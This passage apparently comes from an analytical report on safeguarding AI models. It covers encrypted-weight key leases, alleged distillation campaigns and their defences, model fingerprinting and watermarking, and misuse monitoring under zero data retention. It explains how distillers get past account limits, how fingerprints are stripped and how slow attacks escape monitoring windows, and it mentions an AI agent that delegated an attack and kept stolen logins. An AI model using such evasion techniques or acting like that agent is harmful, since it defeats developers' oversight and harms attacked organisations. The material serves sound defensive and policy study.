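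Ordinary safeguards greatly reduce this threat. A well-run data centre has guards, cameras and logs, and it divides tasks so that no employee can do much harm alone. Cloud companies also store classified government data, which gives them experience with hostile insiders. A company caught stealing a customer's model would probably lose business worth far more than the model. The developer would also know whom to sue and have a good trade-secret claim.

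These safeguards work better against a rogue employee than against an order from senior management, who can change them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume in their design that an attacker controls everything outside the TEE. So a TEE with strong physical protection would be worth having even in the best-run cloud, because it would reduce how much has to be trusted.

An AI Factory means the building's owner could also steal the weights, but it makes theft harder for both the owner's staff and AWS's. A dishonest hospital technician can reach the cabinets but has no login, while a dishonest AWS engineer knows the equipment but has to work on it in the hospital's building. These obstacles help only if the hospital controls who enters the room and AWS notices when a machine goes offline.

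### Key leases

The developer must also decide how long an approved machine may keep the key. In the simplest design, the loader holds the key until it shuts down. If the developer ends the contract, it can refuse to release the key the next time the server starts, but a hospital that never restarts the server can run the model indefinitely.

A key lease gives the key an expiry date. The loader must attest again before the lease ends. If it cannot, it must stop answering requests and erase the weights from memory. With a 7-day lease, a customer whose access the developer has revoked can keep using the model for up to 7 days afterwards.

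The developer could shorten this period by sending a message that tells the loader to stop at once. An honest customer's machine would obey. A dishonest customer could block the message, because the customer controls the network, so the lease still sets the limit for customers that do not cooperate.

A short lease makes the hospital dependent on the key server. Suppose the lease lasts one hour, the loader renews it every 30 minutes, and the key server fails for two hours. The lease has 30 to 60 minutes left when the failure begins, so the hospital loses its model for 60 to 90 minutes. Every other customer on the same terms loses its model too. A failure of the hospital's internet connection has the same effect on the hospital, which may have chosen a local model to avoid relying on that connection.

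If a lease lasts L and the loader renews it every r, the hospital can always keep running the model through a key-server failure of up to L − r. The same lease lets a revoked customer that blocks the stop message keep running the model for at least L − r and at most L.

| Lease | Renewal | Longest key-server failure that never stops the model | How long a revoked customer can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
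| 10 minutes | Every 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 to 10 minutes |
| 1 hour | Every 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 to 60 minutes |
| 1 day | Every 6 hours | 18 hours | 18 to 24 hours |
| 7 days | Every day | 6 days | 6 to 7 days |

No choice of L and r can both give the hospital six days of protection and let the developer cut off a hostile customer within the hour. Adding a second key server helps more than adjusting L and r. If each server works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, both are down for less than three seconds in a 30-day month, so the developer can use a shorter lease without causing many outages. But a faulty update or an expired certificate could disable both at once, and a second server gives attackers another place to look for the master key.

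A lease protects the hospital from a key server outage only while the hospital's own server stays on. The loader keeps its key in protected memory, so a power cut erases it, and the restarted loader must immediately get the key from the key server again. The loader could save the key to disk in a form that only the same chip and program can open. It would then need a trustworthy clock, because the hospital's administrators could set the server's ordinary clock back and make an expired lease look valid.

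How long a lease should be depends on why the developer might need to revoke it. If a customer doesn't pay, a week's delay costs the developer a week's fees. A government order may require a much faster cutoff. When the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 in June 2026, the model went offline within about five hours. If customers had held sealed copies on 7-day leases, Anthropic could have asked them all to stop that evening, but a customer that refused could have kept running the model until its lease expired.

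A lease cannot stop a thief from running weights they have already extracted, because running them no longer requires the loader or the key.

### A site with no network

Some customers, such as defence ministries, run their most sensitive systems disconnected from outside networks. An AI Factory does not suit them as it stands, because its management and updates depend on the parent region. A sealed launch has the same problem, because the loader cannot reach the key server.

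Staff could carry the messages by hand, bringing the challenge into the building on a disk, taking the signed reports out to a connected computer, and bringing the encrypted data key back in. This preserves every check in the launch, but staff would have to repeat the process after a power cut. If the trips take a day, even a brief power cut would leave the ministry without its model for a day.

The developer could instead put a key server inside the ministry. The ministry would then control a machine that can decrypt the weights, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that software rules cannot protect a key in that position. The key server would therefore need its own TEE, which would protect it from administrators. But a physical attack that defeats the TEE around the model would probably defeat this one too.

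Security updates also reach an isolated site late. If a chip maker revokes a stolen signing key, or the developer withdraws a faulty loader, the key server inside the ministry will keep accepting it until somebody brings in an updated list. The ministry might prefer few deliveries, because each disk brought in could carry malicious software.

Long leases reduce the number of trips but delay revocation. With a 90-day lease that staff renew every 30 days, a delivery could be up to 60 days late without the ministry losing the model. If the ministry had a dispute with the developer, it could also keep using the model for two to three months. The developer would receive no logs in the meantime unless the ministry chose to send them.

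The developer therefore has to rely much more on its judgement of the customer. It can require tamper-evident seals on the machines, regular inspections by its own staff and the return of the chips when the contract ends. It can also keep its newest model off such sites and offer an older one, whose theft would do it less harm. A ministry that rejects these conditions could still run an open-weight model, which needs no key.

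## Copying a model through its answers, and proving it

Encryption does not hide a model's answers from the customers of a sealed server or an API. Customers can use those answers to work out some of the model's weights or to train an imitation.

### What each kind of copying yields

Stealing the weights gives the thief the model itself, in full working order.

Someone with API access can sometimes calculate a small part of a model's weights from its outputs. Before a model picks its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. It calculates these scores by multiplying a shorter list of numbers, the hidden state, by a final matrix of weights. If the hidden state has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, every list of 100,000 scores is a mixture of the same 4,096 patterns. An attacker who collects more than 4,096 complete lists can count the patterns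 with standard linear algebra. The count is the size of the hidden state, and the patterns give the final matrix up to an unknown linear transformation.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the final matrices of two older OpenAI models this way for under $20. They estimated that recovering GPT-3.5 Turbo's would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google then limited what their APIs return. The attack recovers only the last layer. In a model with 400 billion weights and a hidden state of 16,000 numbers, the final matrix would hold about 1.6 billion weights, or 0.4% of the total, which is not enough to run the model. A competitor would mainly learn the model's size.

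Distillation produces a different model that imitates the original. The distiller sends the teacher model prompts on the tasks it cares about, saves the answers, and trains a student model to produce similar ones. The student has its own weights and may have a different size and design. It picks up the skills that the prompts covered, and its performance depends on the distiller's own base model, computers and engineers. The distiller can also use the teacher to grade the student's answers during training.

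Most developers now hide some of the output that would help someone copy their models. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a student model learns more from the full reasoning than from the answer alone. Developers therefore often show customers only a summary of the reasoning.

### The allegations

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of harvesting Claude's answers through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted over 16 million exchanges. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for over 150,000, or less than 1% of the total.

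Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies that saw the same activity. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax was still collecting answers when Anthropic released a new Claude model, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. These claims are specific, and a false one would embarrass Anthropic, but it did not publish the logs, so outsiders cannot check the evidence. Anthropic also used the announcement to argue for export controls on AI chips, which would hurt the same competitors.

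Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, extended the accusations to seven Chinese companies. Anthropic attributed the most exchanges to Alibaba, over 151 million between May and July. It attributed over 23 million to Moonshot in the same months, and over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July.

Anthropic said that some of this traffic came from people who thought they were using another model. According to the company, Moonshot had forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days, shown the customers Claude's answers, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Anthropic accused DeepSeek of something similar. If the claim about Moonshot is true, a hospital that used Kimi through Moonshot's own service could have sent patient records to an American company without knowing it. Running the downloaded Kimi weights on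 its own server would have avoided this.

Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Anthropic accused Z.ai of extracting hacking skills while developing GLM-5.3, and Z.ai did not immediately answer a request for comment in October, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

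OpenAI and Google have described similar campaigns. In a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives on 12 February, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, TechInformed reported. OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its outputs automatically and used third-party services to hide their origin. Google disclosed a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to extract Gemini's reasoning. On 30 September OpenAI reported another campaign involving more than 15,000 users, and linked its core to people at Moonshot. Reports from three companies with separate logs are stronger evidence than reports from one, but all three companies compete with the accused firms, and Anthropic shares its findings with other developers.

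Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, repeated the accusations in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named six firms and called distillation the "critical core" of their development. The opening part of the advisory offers little evidence for this, and some of its dates are hard to reconcile. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The agencies also claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 was on sale for three days in June 2026 and came back on 1 July, and Kimi K3 came out in July, so Moonshot could have used the data only late in training.

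### Why limits on single accounts miss a campaign

Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 per account. A hospital that drafts 50 discharge letters a day would pass 670 in two weeks. If Anthropic closed every account that reached that number, it would lose the hospital as a customer, and the distiller would open more accounts.

In three of the other campaigns for which Anthropic gave both figures, accounts averaged at most 26 exchanges a day, about half what the hospital sends or less. Z.ai concentrated its requests on 273 accounts, which averaged about 280 a day each. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports the numbers for Alibaba's spring campaign from a letter Anthropic sent to US lawmakers. Most of the figures are rounded, and several are minimums.

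| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, disclosed in February 2026 | 16 million | 24,000 | 670 | Unknown |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 1,150 | 26 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 1,500 | 270 | 13 |
| Z.ai's extraction of reasoning, ten days in June | 770,609 | 273 | 2,800 | 280 |
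| Moonshot's forwarded requests, ten days | 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 | 6 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | 3 million | 3,500 | 860 | 860 |

Some accounts were busier than the averages show. In the February figures, Moonshot used hundreds of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, so they averaged more than 3,400 each. Z.ai's accounts averaged 280 a day and Alibaba's 860, which would also stand out if each account belonged to one person, but a company's software can easily send that many.

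A limit raises the distiller's costs. With a cap of 100 exchanges a day, Alibaba would have needed 30,000 accounts on its busiest day instead of 3,500, each with a plausible identity and a means of payment. But the companies that sell such access, known as transfer stations, operate on that scale. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that, according to Anthropic, some networks control hundreds of thousands of fraudulent accounts.

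### Defences and what they cost honest customers

Identity checks are meant to make accounts expensive to obtain. In February, Anthropic tightened verification for students, security researchers and start-ups because distillers often set up accounts through those routes. Uren doubts that such checks can defeat the grey market. Intermediaries forge identity documents, and if that fails, they travel to low-income countries and recruit real people to complete the checks in person. Professors, programmers and hobbyists in China also pay for this access, so the market would survive even if AI companies stopped buying it.

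Transfer stations save their customers' conversations with Claude and sell them as training data. Anthropic reports that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought such transcripts. A company can buy them without opening an account, in which case neither an identity check nor the contract ban on competing models applies to it.

Comparing accounts detects copying better than counting each account's requests. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. One such request looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations look suspicious when they come from hundreds of accounts with shared payment methods and matching timing. Transfer stations mix this traffic with ordinary customers' requests to hide the pattern. When Anthropic closed one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another, so Anthropic now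 tries to attribute accounts to an organisation and ban them together. Distillers also spread requests over several developers and clouds, so each company needs the others' records to see the whole campaign.

Developers can also make the answers less useful for training. Claude gives customers a summary of its reasoning, and Anthropic encrypts the original. Since Fable 5.1, new API accounts cannot edit the conversation that led to a piece of reasoning, because distillers had used such edits to extract the reasoning.

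In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that these measures had cut the data harvested from Claude by 90 to 99%. The figure excludes any distillation that Anthropic failed to recognise. Anthropic admits that it has not yet faced a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to evade the new defences. Some distillers may also have switched to other companies' models. IBTimes UK relays a report, based on anonymous sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its controls.

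Even a 99% cut could leave a useful amount of data. One per cent of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges is 1.5 million, ten times what Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. Anthropic found in its own experiments that distillation could produce significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns had collected.

These measures also affect honest customers. Some developers had to rewrite their software to fit the new rules, and the filter blocks up to 0.1% of legitimate requests. A hospital group that sends 1,000 requests a day could have one blocked each day. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for blocked requests in areas where its error rate is below 0.1%.

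The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend going further and subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers, so that the stolen data is less useful. This would be dangerous if a filter mistook a hospital for a distiller. A doctor notices when a summary fails to arrive and can write one by hand, but may not notice a changed detail. Anthropic has already apologised once for weakening Fable 5's answers without telling users.

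### How much a distiller gains

Outsiders can't measure how much these campaigns contributed to the models that followed. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, which argues for sanctions, concedes that the gain probably varies with the skill being copied, the model's design and the distiller's ability to use the data. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, written after the February disclosure, treats the size of the contribution as the central question.

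The volumes suggest that distillation can supplement ordinary training but not replace it. If each of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, they would total 150 million tokens, while DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion. But developers use answers from a stronger model late in training, when a small amount of well-chosen material can change how a model reasons or uses tools. At the same length, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total 151 billion tokens, which is a lot for that stage.

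The agencies are right that the advertised cost of a distilled model can mislead. DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million left out the cost of whatever it had learned from other companies' models. A competitor that pays only for a model's answers, while the original developer paid for the research, can offer similar skills at a lower price.

### Whether it is theft

Companies that call distillation theft point mainly to how distillers obtain the answers. Distillers use accounts under false names, and some of these are paid for with stolen credit cards or use API keys taken from legitimate customers. Those acts would be wrong whatever the distiller did with the answers. The companies also argue that a distilled model does not inherit the original model's safeguards. Anthropic found that a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the collected exchanges contained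 little on those subjects.

However, distillation is standard practice. Developers distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and Anthropic acknowledges that the method is legitimate. Interconnects notes that prominent early research on reasoning models used Gemini's outputs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers to train competing models. A researcher who publishes a model trained on their answers could breach such a ban without committing fraud, so "theft" is a poor description of what the researcher has done.

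Developers have few property rights in their models' ordinary answers. Machine-written answers may have no copyright, and the contracts assign whatever rights exist to the customer. Just Security considers it an open question whether systematically extracted outputs can be trade secrets. Ordinary answers are weak candidates because developers sell them to anyone who pays. Hidden reasoning is a stronger candidate because developers encrypt it and may be able to show that they kept it secret. Unauthorised-access law may fit the fake accounts better than copyright or trade secret law, though an indictment against somebody in China would be hard to enforce.

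The accusers also trained on other people's work. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors, or around $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. This history damages Anthropic's standing to complain, but it does not make the allegations about fake accounts less likely to be true. The authors accused Anthropic of downloading books in bulk from pirate libraries when it could have bought copies and scanned them. In both disputes, the complaint about how the company got the material is stronger than the complaint that a model learned from it.

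### Planting a fingerprint

A developer's logs can show that a company collected its model's answers, but not what the company did with them. The developer has to examine a suspect model to connect it to its source. One way is to look for a fingerprint, a behaviour or pattern that serves as evidence of where a model came from.

Developers can add a fingerprint to a model's weights before releasing them. They write secret prompts, choose an unlikely answer to each, and train the model to give those answers. Anyone who copies the weights also copies the fingerprint. The developer can then send the prompts to a suspected service through its API and check for the chosen answers. This would have given Moonshot stronger evidence than the internal model name that exposed Cursor's use of Kimi.

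Suppose the developer has 10 secret prompts, and an unrelated model has a 1-in-100 chance of giving the planted answer to any of them. The suspect gives 8 of the 10 planted answers. If the matches are independent, the chance of an unrelated model matching at least 8 is

45 × 0.01⁸ × 0.99² + 10 × 0.01⁹ × 0.99 + 0.01¹⁰ ≈ 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁵

or about 4 in 10¹⁵. The 45 is the number of ways to choose which 8 of the 10 prompts match, and the other two terms cover 9 and 10 matches.

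The result depends heavily on matches on different prompts being independent. Suppose that one unrelated model in 100 has picked up the whole set of planted answers, perhaps because its training data included a web page where somebody had leaked the list, and the other 99 have picked up none. Each prompt still has a 1-in-100 chance of matching, but the chance of at least 8 matches is now also 1 in 100, about 2 trillion times the probability in the first calculation. Weaker links between the matches also raise the chance. If all the prompts are strings of nonsense and all the planted answers repeat the last word, an unrelated model that tends to repeat nonsense will match most of them.

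The 1 in 100 rate also needs evidence. A developer that sends its prompts to unrelated models 300 times without a match can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 100, assuming the trials are independent. If the true rate is 1 in 10, the chance of 8 or more matches in 10 independent trials rises to about 4 in 10 million, which would still be strong evidence of copying. If it is 1 in 2, the chance is about 5%.

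A sceptical court would want to know that the developer chose the prompts beforehand. Two models often share some odd answers by chance, and a developer could search for these afterwards and claim to have planted them. The developer can avoid this suspicion by depositing the list with a third party before it releases the model.

### Fine-tuning, merging and deliberate removal

Testing a fingerprint in public reveals it, and the suspect can then train the model to stop giving the fingerprint's answers. A developer therefore needs many secret prompts. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, planted 24,576 fingerprints in a Llama model with 8 billion weights without making it noticeably less useful. The fingerprints survived ordinary fine-tuning. At ten prompts per dispute, that would be enough for more than 2,400 disputes.

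Fingerprints are harder to preserve through merging. People who publish modified models often average the weights of several models with the same design, which weakens any fingerprint that one developer has planted. *MergePrint* (Yamabe, Waseda and colleagues, 2025) trained the fingerprint on a simulated merged model, so that it still worked after a real merge. The developer has to do this before release, because it cannot add anything to copies that people have already downloaded.

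These experiments mostly imitate people who are not trying to hide. Nasery and other colleagues tested deliberate evasion later in 2025, in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* Their attacks bypassed all ten of the recent fingerprinting methods they tested while keeping the models useful to ordinary users. The host has the advantage because it controls everything between the tester and the model. It can, for example, refuse unusual prompts or rewrite the answers, so a test that finds no fingerprint is weak evidence that a model is original. Fingerprints are still useful against a company that never checked for them.

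### Distillation and watermarks

Planted prompts are a poor way to catch distillers, because the student learns from the answers that the distiller collected, and the distiller has no reason to send the teacher's secret prompts. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a teacher can pass on hidden traits through unrelated data. They gave a model a fondness for owls and had it write lists of numbers, and a student trained on those lists also came to prefer owls. But the effect disappeared when the teacher and student had different base models. A trait planted in Claude would therefore probably not reach a student built on Qwen through answers about something else.

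A watermark marks every answer, so the distiller cannot avoid collecting it. In a common design, the software that picks each word uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two halves, in a way that changes with the preceding words, and slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice this, but anyone with the key can count how many words come from the favoured half. In 200 words of unmarked text, about 100 should, give or take 7. The chance of 130 or more doing so by accident is about 1 in 90,000.

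A student that trains on watermarked answers learns some of the watermark's bias in word choice. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) reports detecting such training with less than a 1 in 100,000 probability that the result was due to chance, even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. The experiments did not involve a large company trying to hide its sources. A distiller could have another model paraphrase the answers first, and might mix them with enough other material to make the bias undetectable. The developer also has to watermark its answers before the distiller collects them, which means slightly altering the word choices in every customer's output. A hospital, for example, would want to know that this does not change which drug a summary names.

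### False accusations

Some tests check whether one model derives from another without relying on a signal planted in the model. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) tested whether a suspect model's answers resembled its supposed parent's more closely than unrelated models' answers did. On two collections with over 600 models in total, the test found 80 to 90% of the models derived from the parent, and 90 to 95% of the models it labelled as derived were correctly identified.

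One wrong accusation in 10 or 20 would be too many for a lawsuit, and the share of wrong accusations can rise sharply when a developer searches widely. Suppose a test catches 85% of derived models and wrongly flags 1% of the others. A developer runs it on 10,000 models, of which 100 derive from its own. The test flags 85 of those and 99 unrelated models, so more than half of the accusations are false. A positive result is much more reliable when the developer tests a single company that it already suspects for other reasons.

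Two models can also share habits without one having been copied from the other. A model that calls itself ChatGPT may have learned to do so from web pages that quote ChatGPT. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had built one of its Pangu models from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, citing a correlation of 0.927 between statistics calculated from the two models' weights. Huawei denied it, and critics objected that the correlation was also high between models with separate origins. Such a correlation is weak evidence of copying until somebody has measured how high it usually is between unrelated models.

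The danger remains with newer methods. API-TAIL, the method for catching hosts that substitute one model for another, sometimes flagged apparently honest services and had difficulty distinguishing a model from its predecessor. A developer trying to prove distillation faces a similar problem, because a student model is trained to answer like its teacher.

An open-weight model's published files can also give clues to its origin. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) studied 317,133 models on Hugging Face, where more than half of the licence and modification-method fields were blank. They trained software to fill the gaps using each model's tags and its configuration file, which lists settings such as the number of layers. This can help a hospital guess which licence a poorly labelled model should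 carry. It would not catch a company hiding a model's origin, because anyone can edit a configuration file.

An accusation is most convincing when different kinds of evidence agree. Account records can connect a company to the harvested answers, and a watermark in its next model would suggest that it trained on them. If the developer suspects that its weights were copied, a model that reproduces planted answers from a list the developer deposited before release would be stronger evidence than a general similarity. In the 2026 disputes, the American companies have mainly described account records, which support a claim for breach of contract or fraud better than a claim about how Kimi or Qwen was made.

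## Detecting misuse when the customer holds the data

American developers caught distillers by comparing records of requests across thousands of accounts. The purpose of a single request is often unclear, so these records also help developers find people who use a model to break into computers or develop weapons. But many customers run a model on their own premises, or insist that the host store nothing, so that nobody else can read their prompts. A developer that agrees to this loses most of its ability to detect misuse.

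Some attacks can be detected only by looking across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will get through. Someone using a stolen API key may send requests that look ordinary until they are compared with the key owner's usual traffic. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen login details between sessions.

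### What zero data retention covers

A host that stores nothing after answering can still use an automatic filter to check requests as they arrive and block harmful ones, but it can't compare a request with earlier ones.

Zero data retention also does not prevent all storage of customer data. According to OpenAI's guide to API data, the company normally keeps logs of prompts and answers for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and customers need its approval to have their content left out of these logs. The exemption covers only some features. For example, if a hospital submits the day's patient records overnight as a batch, the data can stay on OpenAI's servers until somebody deletes it. OpenAI also keeps images that its filter flags as possible child sexual abuse material, because it has a legal duty to report them.

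Customers can do little to check whether a host deletes their data. Abdullahi reports in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that the marketplace OpenRouter dropped three hosts and removed 125 endpoints from its zero-retention list. Researchers had found that some prompts were exposed or passed through third parties the hosts had not disclosed.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, Anthropic's 30-day storage rule began with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, applied on every platform and overrode existing zero-retention agreements. It did not affect consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept.

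By default, no Anthropic employee can read a stored conversation. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled procedure, for example after an automated system has flagged it, and each access goes into a log they cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires longer storage. According to Anthropic's current guidance, data retained on Bedrock stays in AWS, whereas the launch terms required AWS to share prompts with Anthropic.

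Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic had predicted the rule would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, citing The Information, gives several examples. A large US utility planned to test whether Fable could run its core power infrastructure, but cancelled because Anthropic would not irrevocably promise zero retention. Nvidia kept its sensitive work off Fable. The aerospace company Northrop Grumman runs open models on servers with no outside connection.

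Regulated companies also have legal reasons to object. A bank has to notify its clients and change its contracts when it lets another company store its data. Other rules limit who may read privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, and an Anthropic reviewer might not qualify, however careful the review. Courts can also order companies to hand over stored data. According to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, OpenAI had to produce 20 million user chats in a lawsuit brought by the New York Times.

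Anthropic's security argument for storing data is sound, because nobody can find patterns in deleted data. The length of the storage period is harder to justify. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) notes that Anthropic argued for storing data for "a meaningful period of time" but never explained why this should be 30 days. A longer period helps catch slower attacks, but it also exposes more data if someone breaks into the store.

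Anthropic soon made exceptions. It did not extend the rule to its latest Opus model, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. It also gave eligible customers temporary zero retention on the Fable models for their own internal business applications. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says the company may withdraw this option, including in response to misuse. Limiting it to internal applications makes sense, because a company usually knows its employees better than it knows the public users of its products.

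### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a longer-term solution that moves the 30-day data store from the company to the customer. Anthropic opened it to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November.

Suppose a hospital group uses the scheme. Anthropic or the cloud company answers each prompt, copies the prompt and answer to storage that the group rents from a cloud company, and deletes its own temporary copy. The group controls the encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's software then looks for suspicious patterns across the stored conversations. On Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud company runs this software. Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz that the software would do "occasional 15-minute scans".

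If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a Safety Case, a report that gives the category of harm and the conversation IDs but not the text. The group's security staff investigate and report back to Anthropic, which also receives an alert but cannot open the conversations.

The scanning software has to decrypt conversations to analyse them, so a customer that holds the encryption keys must still trust the software to report only what Anthropic says it reports. The customer's own staff also have less access than the term "customer-controlled" storage implies. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that the stored records may include the model's reasoning and are in a protected format that the customer's staff cannot read directly. Anthropic may want to keep the reasoning from anyone who would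 use it to train another model. A customer that keeps its own log of prompts can look up the flagged conversations there.

Anthropic does not charge for the scheme, and storage is cheap. If the hospital group produces 2,000 summaries a day, each using 6,500 tokens at about four bytes per token, 30 days of conversations take up about 1.6 gigabytes. Investigating alerts could cost much more. Suppose the software flags one conversation in 10,000 and staff take 20 minutes to check each alert. The hospital group would get about six alerts a month, which would take two hours to check. A bank with a million conversations a day would get 100 alerts a day, which would take more than 33 hours of staff time daily.

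The scheme still has gaps. The software examines a rolling window of traffic, but Help Net Security reports that Anthropic has not disclosed the window's length. An attacker who works slowly enough may never make enough suspicious requests in one window to trigger an alert, although this slows the attack. Keeping each customer's conversations separate could also hide an attack that uses keys stolen from several companies. Anthropic might notice that these companies had similar alerts in the same week, but it could not compare the prompts itself.

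The beta excludes batch results, uploaded files and some agent sessions. According to Abdullahi, it also excludes workspaces in HIPAA mode, named after the US health-privacy law. An American hospital that needs this mode for patient records therefore cannot use the beta for those records. The hospital can ask Anthropic which configurations its healthcare agreement allows for the Fable models, or use an older Claude model that the 30-day rule does not cover.

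### OpenAI's alternatives and checks on site

OpenAI responded to the same problem without first ending zero retention. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) previewed Private Safety Processing. Customers keep the content on infrastructure they control, automated systems look for patterns across requests, and OpenAI receives only the category and severity of any alert. OpenAI can use this information to decide whether to act against the customer.

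OpenAI's guide says it may also deny specific customers zero retention for a model, after notifying them in writing. Under one option, OpenAI stores the content in encrypted form, and its staff may review it only if legally required. Under another, called Safety Retention, OpenAI may keep and read flagged content if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

| Arrangement | Where the conversations stay | Who can review flagged content |
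|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic's systems or the cloud company's | Approved reviewers |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Customer's cloud storage | Customer's staff |
| OpenAI's zero retention with Private Safety Processing | Customer's infrastructure | Customer's staff |
| OpenAI's private retention | OpenAI's infrastructure, encrypted | Nobody at OpenAI unless the law requires it |
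| OpenAI's Safety Retention | OpenAI keeps flagged content | OpenAI's reviewers |

All of these arrangements limit what happens to prompts after the model has answered. OpenAI is also testing private inference, which would hide prompts from the company even while its computers process them. Metz describes this as an early (alpha) test, so customers cannot yet rely on it.

Private inference can still include safety checks. A filter could run next to the model inside a TEE and send out only a warning. OpenAI's Tetali argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a conference talk, that encryption and attestation can support strong safeguards as well as privacy. The customer would still have to trust the chip maker and the monitoring software. A customer who inspected that software to check that no prompts leak out would also learn what the filter looks for. An outside auditor could inspect the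 filter instead and approve its measurement.

A customer probably cannot switch off the automated checks in an AWS AI Factory, because AWS operates the machines. A developer that sends encrypted weights to a hospital's own servers could get similar protection by releasing the decryption key only to a program that includes such checks. The developer would still have to decide who receives the warnings.

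### When the customer is the misuser

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works best when the customer is a victim of the misuse. If someone steals a hospital's key and uses it, or a hospital employee uses Claude to attack another company, the hospital's security staff have a strong reason to investigate. They can also read the conversations and know which employee was supposed to have the key.

The scheme is much weaker if the customer's management is responsible for the misuse. Suppose a small security company has passed Anthropic's eligibility checks but uses Claude to break into its clients' competitors. The software detects the pattern and sends the Safety Case to the company, which alerts management that the misuse has been noticed. The company can then report that its staff were testing a client's network with permission. Anthropic has an alert but cannot read the conversations to check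 this explanation.

Anthropic can still respond to the alert by blocking further requests or closing the account, because its usage policy and real-time safety filters continue to apply. But without the content, it will have trouble telling a criminal from an honest customer with unusual work. As in a wide search for copied models, false alarms could outnumber real cases. If 10 of 10,000 customers misuse the model, and the software flags nine of them and 1% of the honest customers, about 100 of the 109 flagged accounts would belong to honest customers.

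Careful vetting reduces the harm but doesn't solve this problem. If it cut the number of misusers from 10 to one, about 99% of the flagged customers would be honest, so Anthropic would have even less reason to believe any single alert.

Repeated alerts are better evidence of misuse than a single alert, unless the customer has an innocent reason for them. A company whose business is testing network security might trigger one every month. Account details, such as a change of payment method or a sudden increase in traffic, can help distinguish misuse from legitimate work.

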